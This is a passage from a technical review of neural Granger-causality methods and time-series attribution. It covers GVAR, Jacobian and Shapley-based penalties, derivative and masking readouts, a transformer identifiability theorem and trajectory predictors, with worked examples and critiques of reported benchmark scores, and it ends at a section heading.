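Marcinkevičs and Vogt turn the coefficients into a graph by taking the median absolute value of each coefficient over time, then the largest of these medians across the lags. The median makes the score robust, but it can miss effects that occur at fewer than half the time steps. If a coefficient is 5 at 40% of the steps and zero at the rest, its median is zero.

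GVAR's training doesn't produce exact zeros, so the graph requires a threshold. Marcinkevičs and Vogt choose it by training a second GVAR on the same data in reverse order, where they expect the edges to point the other way. In the report's first example, Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1) + e(t), the edge from X to Y becomes exactly that, an edge from Y to X. In reversed time, knowing Y(t+1) lowers the error variance for X(t) from 1 to 0.90, while knowing X(t+1) doesn't improve the prediction of Y(t) from Y(t+1).

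The procedure flips the edges of the reversed graph back and compares it with the original at a series of thresholds, such as keeping the strongest 10%, 20% or 30% of edges in both. It selects the threshold at which the two graphs agree best, measured by balanced accuracy. Earlier work proved that time reversal is valid for linear autoregressions, but it is a heuristic for nonlinear systems.

Two graphs with no edges would agree perfectly, as would two graphs with every edge. Marcinkevičs and Vogt therefore set the agreement to zero for these cases and for graphs in which series affect only themselves. This excludes useless answers, but it also makes the procedure find edges between unrelated series.

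On Lorenz-96 with 20 series and 500 steps, GVAR had an AUROC of 0.997 at F = 10 and 0.970 at F = 40, and its thresholded graphs had balanced accuracies of 0.982 and 0.885. At F = 40 the cMLP ranked edges slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.979, but it kept far too many of them. When every nonzero group counted as an edge, only 68.3% of its decisions about individual edges were correct, compared with 84.2% for a graph with no edges between different series.

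The simulated brain signals were harder. With 15 regions and 200 steps, GVAR's AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.663 for the cLSTM, 0.616 for the cMLP and 0.615 for a linear autoregression. TCDF, an attention-based network that had done poorly on Lorenz-96, scored highest, at 0.812.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt tuned every method's settings, such as λ, to recover the known graph as well as possible. That keeps the comparison fair, but all the scores are higher than a user could expect on real data, where there is no known graph to tune against.

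### Penalising derivatives

First-layer weights and GVAR's coefficients are only parts of a network, and may not match how the whole network behaves. The derivative of the forecast with respect to an input avoids this problem because it covers every path through the network and does not depend on how the input's effect is split between the layers' weights. In *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) train one network for all the series and penalise its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every forecast with respect to every input. In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a similar design with a penalty on absolute derivatives.

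Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality*, argue that such local measures can miss global dependencies. They treat the search for Granger causes as a feature-importance problem and propose an information-theoretic Shapley value, Info-Shap. Roudane (2026), in *shapneurgc*, an independent implementation of their method, gives the formula as

φᵢⱼ = E[Jᵢⱼ²] + ½ Σₖ E[|Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ|], with the sum over every input k other than j.

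Here Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of the forecast of series i with respect to input j, which is one series at one lag, and E is the average over the data. The first term is the input's individual effect. The second comes from a game that assigns a value to each pair of inputs, and the Shapley value divides that value equally between the two. Because the game involves only single inputs and pairs, the formula avoids the sum over all subsets that makes Shapley values slow to compute.

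In the forecast 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1), the derivatives are 0.5 and 0.4. Info-Shap is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 for Y(t−1) and 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26 for X(t−1).

The second term, which Roudane calls "interaction", is positive whenever the forecast is sensitive to two inputs at the same time. This is not interaction in the usual sense, because the term is 0.10 for both inputs in this forecast even though their effects only add up. Roudane's introductory example uses data from a linear autoregression, which has no interactions, and 79.8% of the total Info-Shap still falls in this term. A large share is therefore not evidence that simpler measures have missed something.

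### When a zero value means no Granger causality

Yang and colleagues state that Info-Shap is zero exactly when there is no Granger causality. If the forecast doesn't depend on input j, then the derivative Jᵢⱼ is zero everywhere, and so is every term in the formula. Conversely, if Info-Shap is zero, then E[Jᵢⱼ²] must be zero, because no term can be negative. The derivative is then zero throughout the data, and the forecast does not change with input j.

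This second step depends on several conditions:

- The network must be differentiable. A network with a hard threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, even though its output jumps when an input crosses the threshold. Training with the penalty needs second derivatives as well.
- The input must vary continuously. The function 3x² − 2x³ has a derivative of zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, but its output rises from 0 to 1. If x is a yes-or-no variable, Info-Shap can be zero for an input that the forecast depends on.
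- The network must have learned the true relationship. With a large enough penalty, training drives every derivative to zero, including those of real Granger causes.

The argument uses only the first term of the formula, so the average squared derivative has the same property by itself. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to prefer Info-Shap to a penalty on the Jacobian. The name "Shapley" is no reason to prefer it either, since Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, found that selecting inputs by their Shapley values does not generally give the smallest or most accurate model.

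Yang and colleagues turn Info-Shap into two penalties for use in training. The exact one, Shap, adds up the values of all inputs and forecasts. For a single forecast at one time step, the sum simplifies to

½ (sum of squared derivatives) + ½ (sum of absolute derivatives)².

The penalty is therefore closely related to those on absolute derivatives, which helps explain why they perform so similarly. The other penalty, F-Shap, estimates the individual and pair terms from random combinations of derivatives and gives each term its own weight. F-Shap takes less computation when there are many series. Both penalties work with any differentiable network.

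### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The table gives AUROC on Lorenz-96. The rows from different studies are not directly comparable, because the simulations and the tuning differ.

| Reported by | Series × steps | Method | F = 10 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and colleagues | 20 × 1,000 | cMLP | 0.984 | 0.955 |
| Tank and colleagues | 20 × 1,000 | cLSTM | 0.960 | 0.944 |
| Marcinkevičs and Vogt | 20 × 500 | cLSTM | 0.958 | 0.661 |
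| Marcinkevičs and Vogt | 20 × 500 | GVAR | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 × 1,000 | cMLP | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 × 1,000 | GVAR | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 × 1,000 | Absolute derivatives | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Roudane | 20 × 1,000 | Absolute derivatives | 0.719 | 0.981 |
| Roudane | 20 × 1,000 | Shap | 0.722 | 0.988 |
| Roudane | 20 × 1,000 | F-Shap | 0.670 | 0.744 |

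The 2018 and 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest, since several methods score almost perfectly on the usual version of Lorenz-96. Roudane's version is harder at F = 10. It samples the system five times as often as Tank's and adds measurement noise, which probably hides much of the change between steps.

Shap scores higher than the penalty on absolute derivatives by 0.003 at F = 10 and 0.007 at F = 40. Roudane takes the consistent direction of these differences as support for the theory, but they are smaller than the variation between the three simulated data sets. On a linear autoregression with 10 series, three lags and 1,000 steps, the scores were 0.995 and 0.988. The choice between exact and random calculation makes a much larger difference, as F-Shap scored 0.744 at F = 40.

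Methods that score almost perfectly on Lorenz-96 do worse on harder simulations. Liu and colleagues also used DREAM4, a set of five simulated gene networks with 100 genes and 210 time points each. The cMLP's AUROC ranged from 0.509 to 0.652 and GVAR's from 0.554 to 0.662. Their own method did better, but still only scored from 0.625 to 0.782.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable graph either. Yang and colleagues select edges with a knockoff filter, which adds artificial copies of the inputs and keeps the real inputs that score clearly higher than their copies. Roudane tried this on the linear autoregression, where 30 of the 100 possible edges were real. The filter was set to allow 10% false edges, but it accepted all 100, so 70% were false. Another method refits the network on 30 parts of the data and keeps the edges that are among the strongest in at least 70% of the fits. It gave 29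 edges, 28 of them real.

Tuning on the known graph has also continued. According to Roudane, in the official code, MerlynYang's *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality (SRNGC)*, three of the four notebooks that collect results use the test score to choose the model.

### A correct graph is not an explanation of one forecast

A perfect AUROC does not show that a method can explain individual forecasts, because the influence of each series changes over time while the true graph stays the same. In Lorenz-96, for example, when xᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₋₂ are both 5 and xᵢ₋₁ is 8, the product (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ is zero. Raising xᵢ₋₁ to 9 would leave the product at zero, but raising xᵢ₊₁ to 6 would increase it to 8. An explanation that gives all four causes equal importance at every step would have a perfect AUROC but be wrong at this step.

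AUROC also ignores the order of the true edges among themselves. A method can rank the weakest cause first and the strongest last among the true edges and still get a perfect score, as long as every true edge ranks above every false one. Someone who wants to know which inputs mattered most to a forecast mainly needs that order.

The graph also describes the simulator, not the forecaster. A trained network may rely on a series that has no influence in the simulation but happened to correlate with the outcome in the training data. An accurate explanation would then give that series a high score, which the benchmark would count as a mistake. The difference matters most for ordinary forecasters, which are trained without a selection penalty that would push them to drop such a series.

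In real data, one variable can help predict another even if intervening on the first would not change the second, and this is true even setting aside unobserved variables. Roudane applied Shap to ten monthly series on the US economy from 1960 to 2026. The edge from the ten-year Treasury yield to the central bank's policy rate appeared in all 20 subsamples. Bond traders try to anticipate the central bank, so the yield can move first without causing the decision. The edge from the policy rate to real activity, which textbooks treat as a causal channel, appeared in none of the subsamples.

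Simulations could test a method's scores for single forecasts better than they have so far. The Lorenz-96 equations give the exact effect of changing any variable at any moment, so researchers could compare a method's scores with those effects at each time step. Marcinkevičs and Vogt came closest to this when they plotted GVAR's coefficients over time for one predator and one prey species, but their numerical test of the coefficients' signs used only the median coefficient over the whole series.

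## Reading Granger causes from an ordinary trained forecaster

An ordinary forecaster is trained only to reduce its forecast errors. Without a selection penalty, nothing pushes its unneeded weights to zero, so nearly every input keeps some influence on every forecast. Useful inputs may still change the forecasts or lower the errors much more than useless ones do. If researchers could measure this difference after training, they could explain forecasters already in use. They would also not have to choose a penalty weight, which studies of selection penalties mostly tuned on a known graph.

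### Derivatives of the forecast

Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, read the derivatives

Jᵢⱼₖ(t) = ∂fᵢ / ∂xⱼ(t−k)

from trained networks. Here fᵢ is the forecast of series i, and xⱼ(t−k) is the value of series j k steps earlier. Each time step has its own derivative, which serves as a local score, and an average over time gives a global one. They call the method Jacobian Granger causality (JGC).

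The paper's notation switches between the absolute value of the average and the average of the absolute values. These differ when an effect changes sign. In Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, xᵢ₋₁ acts on xᵢ with a strength of xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂. All variables in the ring have the same long-run average, so this strength averages to zero, and taking the absolute value after averaging would hide a true cause. JGC's perfect AUROC on Lorenz-96 at F = 10 suggests that the code takes absolute values before averaging.

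JGC's networks differ slightly from ordinary forecasters. Each series has its own network, whose first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight before the inputs mix, and training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of these weights' absolute values. Suryadi and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 2.5 on linear autoregressions and Lorenz-96. JGC's F-score changed little over that range, while the cMLP's was sensitive to λ. Neither test included JGC without a penalty, but GVAR's F-score fell sharply in one of them when λ was zero, so omitting the penalty may be risky.

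To turn scores into a graph, JGC trains three networks per target and discards inputs that score below 1% of the largest score. It then keeps the inputs at the top of each ranking until it reaches one missing from any of the three lists. If the rankings are A, B, C, D, then B, A, D, and then A, B, E, D, the procedure accepts A and B. It rejects D, which is on all three lists, because D ranks below C in the first and below E in the third, and C and E are each on only one list. The idea is that real causes should rank high every time, while the order of irrelevant inputs should vary.

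The table gives AUROC for finding the right series, whatever the lag.

| Data | Series × steps | JGC | GVAR | cMLP | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 10 × 500 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.882 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 20 × 500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.862 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 20 × 500 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.645 |
| Simulated brain signals | 15 × 200 | 0.886 | 0.668 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
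| Predators and prey | 20 × 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.897 | 0.698 |

JGC mostly performs about as well as GVAR, but it did better on the brain signals and on a two-series system in which y(t) depends on the product of y(t−1) and x(t−10). In that system, JGC found the correct lags with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.952 for GVAR. GVAR computes the coefficients for each lag from the values at that lag alone, so it cannot represent a product across lags, whereas the derivative readout can. As in earlier studies, the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the known graph.

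Because the derivatives are computed at each time step, they can also show a relationship changing over time. Suryadi and colleagues simulated ten series over 900 steps and replaced all the coefficients at steps 300 and 600. The network's derivatives shifted at both points when it received the time t as an extra input, but it could not learn the change without t. The researchers then applied the method to weekly returns of 44 banks and financial institutions from 2006 to 2020. For some target banks, the derivative for another bank fell towards zero around the financial crisis of 2007–2008, though there is no known graph to check this against.

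### Inputs from the same time step

Suryadi and colleagues attribute JGC's lead on the brain signals to the fact that its network, when predicting series i at time t, also receives the other series at time t. TCDF is the only other method in the comparison that does this.

Their argument starts from a quantity z that changes continuously at the rate g(x). Between two measurements, z changes by the integral of g(x) over the interval. They write this integral as a difference between a function of x(t) and the same function of x(t−1). This is not correct in general, because the integral depends on the whole path of x between the measurements. If x varies smoothly, however, the change in z is roughly the average of g(x(t−1)) and g(x(t)), so a network that only has x(t−1) is missing one of the two values it needs. It may then use other series that predict x(t), and these would appear as false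 causes of z.

The same equation reveals a cost. If g(x) = x, the approximation rearranges to

x(t) ≈ 2(z(t) − z(t−1)) − x(t−1).

A network that predicts x(t) from current values of other series can rely heavily on z(t), although z has no effect on x. The derivative readout would then report an edge from z to x. Using current values also drops Granger's condition that causes precede their effects, and a forecaster of x(t) would not yet know z(t). The choice seems to have helped on the brain signals, which have long gaps between measurements, but the readout then measures what helps to reconstruct a series rather than what helps to forecast it.

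### Dropping a series from one trained network

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, use a setup closer to ordinary training. They train a single network to forecast all the series, with two standard regularisers and no selection penalty. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them.

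After training, they set the whole past of one series to zero and compare the network's squared error on test data with and without the mask. They keep dropout switched on and repeat the comparison Q times. In each repetition the same hidden units are off in both runs, so the mask is the only difference. The score for an edge from series i to series j is

(number of repetitions in which masking i raises the error for j) / Q.

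A second version trains a classifier to distinguish errors made with the mask from errors made without it. If the classifier separates them easily and the masked errors are larger on average, i counts as a Granger cause of j.

Computing both errors with the same weights has an advantage over retraining, because two training runs can differ by more than the effect of one series. This variation probably explains why retraining failed for Tank and colleagues.

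The score measures how consistently masking a series makes the forecast worse, regardless of how much worse. A series scores 1 if masking it raises the error in every repetition, whether from 1.000 to 1.001 or from 1.000 to 2.000. The repetitions also aren't independent, because they share one set of trained weights and one set of test data. An irrelevant series that happens to lower the error slightly on that test period could do so in almost every repetition. Testing on several periods would reveal this coincidence, but varying the hidden units may not.

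Sultan and Ombao also compared three ways of training:

- Dropout applies only to the hidden units, so the network always receives every series.
- The network forecasts each training case twice, once with all series and once with a random selection set to zero, and training minimises the sum of the two errors.
- The network makes only the forecast with a random selection set to zero.

Training with input dropout changes what masking a series measures. When a network has always been trained on all its inputs, masking a series shows how much that particular network relies on it. Input dropout also trains the network to forecast from subsets of the inputs, so masking gives a result closer to that of retraining without the masked series. For example, if two barometers always agree, a network trained with input dropout can learn to use whichever one is available, and masking either one then barely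 increases the forecast error.

The smallest experiments used three series and 1,000 steps, with three data sets for each structure. AUROC was 1.00 when one series drove the other two and when two series drove the third. In a chain, the simplest case of mediated influence, A affects B and B affects C. There, AUROC averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18. A chain has two true edges and four false ones between different series, which gives eight pairs of a true and a false edge to compare. These figures would result if the readout ranked every pair correctly in two data sets and five of the eight in the third. If that is what happened, it failed badly on one of the three chains.

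Sultan and Ombao report that a network regularised only by hidden dropout and weight decay also learned the graph, both on a linear autoregression with three lags and on Lorenz-96 with 20 series. This is encouraging because anyone can tune these regularisers by forecast error without knowing the graph. But the results are averages over four runs for the autoregression and two for Lorenz-96. The paper lists six existing methods for comparison but gives no table of their scores, so it does not show what a selection penalty would have added.

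They also trained networks on 20 seconds of brain recordings from each of ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy people. The average graph for the patients lacked connections from frontal to temporal and central regions that the healthy group's graph had. With ten people per group and no significance test, the difference could be due to chance.

### A theorem about derivatives

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make a much stronger claim. They prove that, under stated assumptions, derivatives identify the true causes of each series, and they read these derivatives from transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their theorem concerns the quantity

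H = E[(∂ log p(xᵢ(t) | past) / ∂xⱼ(t−k))²],

where p is the probability density of the next value of series i given the past of all series, and E is the average over the data. The theorem states that xⱼ(t−k) is a direct cause of xᵢ(t) exactly when H is greater than zero.

If the noise is Gaussian with a constant variance σ², H simplifies to G/σ², where G is the average squared derivative of the best forecast. In the example Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1) + e(t), with a noise variance of 1, H is 0.25 for Y(t−1) and 0.16 for X(t−1). Raising the noise variance to 4 would lower these values to 0.0625 and 0.04.

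Unlike Granger's comparison of error variances, H can also detect an influence that changes only the spread of Y. If Y(t) always has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exp(0.3 X(t−1)), G is zero, but H is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The networks in the experiments would not benefit from this, because Wang and colleagues train them on squared error and measure how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs.

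The proof first shows that H is zero exactly when the input carries no information about the next value beyond what all the other inputs carry. It then uses the assumptions to show that only direct causes carry such extra information. Neither step requires a transformer. As the researchers acknowledge, any model that fits the conditional distribution well enough would work, and a simple convolutional network performed comparably in many of their tests. The word "inherently" in the title is therefore too strong a claim about transformers.

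The second step, which turns prediction into causation, depends on four assumptions:

- Hidden influences must not make a series that is not a cause informative about the target once the direct causes are known. This allows some hidden variables but excludes the typical hidden common cause, such as air pressure when the data contain only a barometer and rainfall.
- Series must not affect each other within a single time step.
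- The window of past values must be long enough to include every direct cause.
- The data must be "faithful" to the graph, which means that no real influence cancels out exactly.

Few data sets record every relevant variable, and many are sampled too slowly to show the delay between cause and effect. In monthly data, for example, an effect that takes a day happens within a single step. Making the input window long enough is easier, but each extra lag adds inputs and therefore requires more data.

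Wang and colleagues regard violations of the fourth as practically impossible, because an exact cancellation disappears when any coefficient changes slightly. This is a good argument when coefficients arise by accident, but control systems are designed to cancel influences. If an unrecorded heater offsets every change in outdoor temperature, the outdoor temperature is a cause of the indoor temperature but does not help predict it. Real heaters are imperfect, so H would probably be slightly above zero, but detecting the difference could take a lot of data.

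The theorem also assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that none is determined by the others. If two barometers always give the same reading, the data never include a change in one without the other, so the derivative with respect to each is undefined.

The causal conclusion thus comes from the assumptions, and the researchers describe predictive dependence as a consequence of the causal structure, not its foundation. Halbert White and Xun Lu showed in 2010 that Granger causality and direct causation almost coincide if hidden influences are harmless in this sense. The new theorem adds the assumption of faithfulness, which makes the match exact, and provides a quantity to compute. It identifies which inputs have an H of zero, but does not establish that a larger H means a more important input.

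### From the theorem to a transformer

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the squared derivative with a relevance score computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method multiplies each input by the derivative of the forecast with respect to it, after adjusting how the derivative passes through attention and other nonlinear parts of the network. An input whose current value is zero therefore gets no relevance, even if the derivative is large. The edge's score is the average absolute relevance.

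Applied to the ideal forecaster in the example, with Gaussian noise, the readouts compare as follows:

| Readout | X(t−1) | Y(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute derivative | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average squared derivative, G | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average absolute relevance | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Error increase when masked with the mean | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Y(t−1) ranks first by all four measures, but it is 1.25 times as important as X(t−1) by the first and about 2.4 times by the last. Sultan and Ombao's measure, a share of repetitions, would be close to 1 for both inputs given enough test data.

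A trained network gives every input some relevance, so the transformer method also needs a cut-off. For each series, it keeps the k inputs with the highest scores. The main simulations had ten series with about three causes each and set k to 3, so the method was given the approximate number of true edges. On linear data its F1 score was 0.95, which is as high as this rule allows, because the rule always selects 30 edges and the graphs had about 27 on average. The ranking of inputs was therefore practically perfect.

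Nonlinear data were harder. The figures are F1 scores averaged over data sets of 50,000 to a million steps.

| How the causes act | Transformer | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Monotonic curves | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Mixture of piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

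PCMCI tests each possible edge for dependence after accounting for other variables, here with a linear test, and VAR-LiNGAM fits a linear model. The transformer was usually the best of the three on nonlinear data, but PCMCI came close twice and won once, so the paper's claim to surpass existing methods "greatly" does not hold in every setting. The tables for long lags also probably contain a mistake, because several comparison methods have identical scores, to the last digit, on the linear and nonlinear data.

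The method needs a lot of data when relationships change over time. In one test the linear graph changed completely from one stretch of the data to the next:

| Number of different graphs | 50,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that more data always helped, but with ten graphs, even a million steps gave an F1 score of only 0.25. By comparison, monthly economic data since 1960 have about 800 steps. The transformer needed less data when only a small part of the graph changed each time, which is probably more realistic.

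The F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 with three hidden variables, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten. Recall was 1.00 throughout, so every true edge was still among the top three for its target. The reported precision matches a method that always selects 30 edges while the number of true edges among the observed series falls from about 27 to about 13. A perfect ranking would have had the same F1 scores, so these results do not support the researchers' conclusion that the transformer learns spurious links. Hidden variables probably did create spurious links in these data, because PCMCI, which does not fix the number of edges, went from 25 false edges to 53. Measuring their effect on the transformer would require a score that does not depend on the number of edges selected, such as AUROC.

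Attention weights were a poor substitute for relevance. They revealed little about the graph in four-layer transformers, though they did much better in one-layer ones. Relevance also tends to favour the most recent step, even when the true cause lies further back. Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and found that the resulting change in the forecast correlated strongly with relevance. Because the shift was an intervention on the network's input, this result supports relevance as a description of the trained network.

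The closest test of a forecaster already in use examined Chronos-2, a large model pretrained on many kinds of time series. It forecast three linear data sets well, but the graph of Granger causes read from it was inaccurate. Further training on those data sets improved both the forecasts and the graph. The researchers call current models of this kind "noisy zero-shot discoverers" that may not yet be practical for real applications.

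Their most realistic data came from CausalTime, a benchmark of generated series about air quality, traffic and medicine. For this test they replaced their transformer with a version that has one layer and one attention head, and added a sparsity constraint on its gradients, so it was no longer an ordinary forecaster. Its AUROC was 0.866 on air quality, 0.703 on traffic and 0.724 on medicine. The Jacobian penalty of Zhou and colleagues scored higher on all three, with 0.928, 0.729 and 0.754. A plain two-layer network with the same gradient readout as the transformer scored 0.913, 0.635 and 0.872.

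Language models are also transformers trained to predict what comes next. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) equates predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) with Granger causal inference. On this view, a prompt Granger-causes the tokens that follow if knowing it makes them easier to predict. Bai measures the flow of information with directed information, which sums over each step how much the input so far reduces uncertainty about the next output. This total does not rank the prompt's tokens. If a prompt reduces uncertainty by 5 bits, one word may account for all of it, or several words may contribute only in combination. Ranking the tokens requires a separate comparison for each token or group of tokens, and a rule for removing them. The transformer theorem does not provide such a rule, because tokens are discrete and a derivative describes only small continuous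 changes.

### When a forecaster misses a real influence

All these readouts assume that the network has learned the relationships in the data. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, examined trajectory predictors, for which this assumption was doubtful. These models forecast where a pedestrian, cyclist or car will move next, based on its past path and the paths of others nearby. Their designers had attributed part of the models' accuracy to reasoning about how people and vehicles react to each other.

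Makansi and colleagues tested this with Shapley values, using the model's error as the quantity to divide among the inputs. An input scores well if including it improves the forecast. The predictors represent a scene as a graph, so the researchers removed a neighbour by cutting the edge between it and the target. Replacing the neighbour's path with zeros or a random path would still have left someone in the scene. They replaced the target's own past with that of a person standing still.

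Scenes contain different neighbours, so averaging the score of "neighbour 3" across scenes would be meaningless. The researchers instead took the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene and averaged over scenes:

social interaction score = E[maxⱼ φⱼ],

where φⱼ is the Shapley value of neighbour j. Taking the maximum favours finding an influence. Suppose two neighbours are useless and each scores +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The higher of the two is +0.1 in three cases out of four, so the average is 0.05. With four such neighbours it is 0.0875. A small positive score in a crowded scene is therefore weak evidence of interaction, while a score near zero is fairly strong evidence that the model ignores everyone else.

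The tests covered Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet, three leading predictors from 2020, and a modified Trajectron++ with a separate connection to each neighbour. The data came from three standard benchmarks:

- ETH-UCY has five scenes with 1,536 pedestrians.
- The Stanford Drone Dataset has 20 scenes with more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others.
- nuScenes is a large collection of driving data.

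Makansi and colleagues found that the predictors relied only on the target's own past on these benchmarks, and not on its neighbours. On a fourth data set, SportVU, which records sports players and contains much more interaction, the models used other players to some extent.

Pedestrians influence each other, for example by stepping aside, but someone who read Granger causes from the first group of models would conclude that they don't. Such moments are rare and short, so a model can achieve a low average error by continuing each path smoothly. The near-zero scores therefore show that the trained models failed to learn an influence that exists. The same kinds of model can learn interactions from the SportVU data, which suggests that much of the fault lies with the benchmarks, where learning interactions does little to reduce a model's error.

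A low score alone does not show whether an influence is absent, too rare to affect the average error, or present but not learned by the model. If a better forecaster predicts more accurately with the neighbours' paths than without them, the neighbours carry useful information that the first model missed. Newer trajectory predictors may use neighbours more than those from 2020 did, but a lower average error would not establish this, because a model can also improve by extending each person's own path more accurately.

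## Correlated inputs in a time series

Some trajectory predictors ignore a real influence. Importance scores can make the opposite error and credit an input that the model never uses. This happens easily in time series because consecutive values are usually similar. If a flood-forecasting model uses only today's river level, yesterday's level will still correlate with its forecasts. Yesterday's level then has only a mediated influence, through today's level.

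### A two-step process

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), tests importance methods on the smallest example of this problem. A series has two observed values, X₁ and X₂, and a model forecasts the third. The second value depends on the first:

X₂ = δX₁ + ε,

where ε is random noise with variance 1, independent of X₁. There are three models:

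- f₁ = βX₂ uses only the latest value.
- f₂ = βX₂ + γX₁ uses both values.
- f₃ = βX₂ + γ(X₂ − δX₁) runs on data without noise, where X₂ is always exactly δX₁. The bracket is then zero, so f₃ differs from f₁ only on inputs that never occur.

The calculations below use β = 1, γ = δ = 0.5 and a standard normal X₁, which fit the gradient scores in the preprint. If X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, both f₁ and f₃ forecast 1. For the impossible input X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, f₁ still forecasts 1 but f₃ forecasts 1.5.

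The preprint sets two requirements for importance scores. On-distribution evaluation requires that two models receive the same scores if they give the same output on every input that can occur. Conditional separation requires that an input score zero if it adds no information about the model's output once the other inputs are known. The second requirement applies Granger's comparison to the model's output instead of the real outcome. Under these requirements, X₁ should score zero for f₁ and f₃, and above zero for f₂.

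| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, and TS-MULE adapts LIME. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

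All these methods give X₁ a score above zero for f₃. ShapTime and TS-MULE also do so for f₁, but TS-MULE's score is 0.01, and it fails only because the preprint counts that as an edge.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

The preprint's proof sketch on SHAP contradicts this table. According to the sketch, both marginal and conditional SHAP credit X₁ under f₁, where its influence is mediated, and so does TimeSHAP. But in the table, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both score 0.00 under f₁.

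The claim that SHAP gives credit to a mediated input is true only of the conditional variant. Marginal SHAP replaces a missing input with values from other cases, regardless of the inputs that remain. Since f₁ does not use X₁, replacing X₁ never changes the output, and its score is zero. Conditional SHAP averages over the values of X₂ that tend to occur with the known value of X₁. Adding X₁ first changes the expected output from 0 to 0.5X₁, while adding it after X₂ changes nothing. The score for X₁ is the average of these two changes, 0.25X₁.

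The confusion probably comes from the word "marginal". The preprint's appendix defines marginal influence as the average size of E[f | X₁] − E[f], which measures how far the expected output moves when someone learns X₁ and nothing else. This difference is the first step of conditional SHAP, not marginal SHAP.

The appendix proves that this quantity cannot separate direct from mediated influence. It is proportional to |βδ| for f₁ and to |βδ + γ| for f₂, and these are equal if γ = −2βδ. If γ = −βδ, it is zero for f₂, although f₂ uses X₁. But the proof does not cover KernelSHAP, which computes a different quantity.

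### When one value is an exact multiple of the other

In the preprint, an input has an edge to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs and the model's other forecasts are known. For f₃, this definition removes the edge from X₁, because X₂ alone determines the forecast. But X₁ also determines X₂, and therefore the forecast, so the edge from X₂ is removed as well. No input then has an edge to the forecast, even though the forecast changes from case to case. The preprint's diagrams, however, keep the edge from X₂.

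A method that evaluates models only on-distribution cannot tell which of the two inputs a model uses. On the noise-free data, a model that computes X₂ and a model that computes 0.5X₁ always give the same output, so the method must give them the same scores.

The nonzero scores for f₃ are therefore wrong only for some purposes. If a sensor fault raises X₁ by 1 and leaves X₂ alone, f₃ lowers its forecast by 0.25, as the gradient predicts. An engineer who wants to know how the model reacts to a broken sensor needs that number. The preprint also proposes a test for explanations on real data: if an explanation has no edge from an input, changing that input while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. This test would detect the response of f₃ to X₁, so the explanation that the preprint considers correct for f₃ would fail it.

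The conclusion about f₃ is also sensitive to noise. Any amount of Gaussian noise in X₂ makes every pair of values possible. The two models then differ on inputs that can occur, so the edge from X₁ exists.

Conditioning on the model's other forecasts causes a further problem. Suppose a model predicts 0.5X₂ for the next step and 0.25X₂ for the step after. Each forecast determines the other, so the definition removes both edges from X₂, even though X₂ is the only input the model uses. The preprint's requirement of conditional separation avoids this problem because it conditions only on the other inputs.

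### Which of two identical inputs gets the credit

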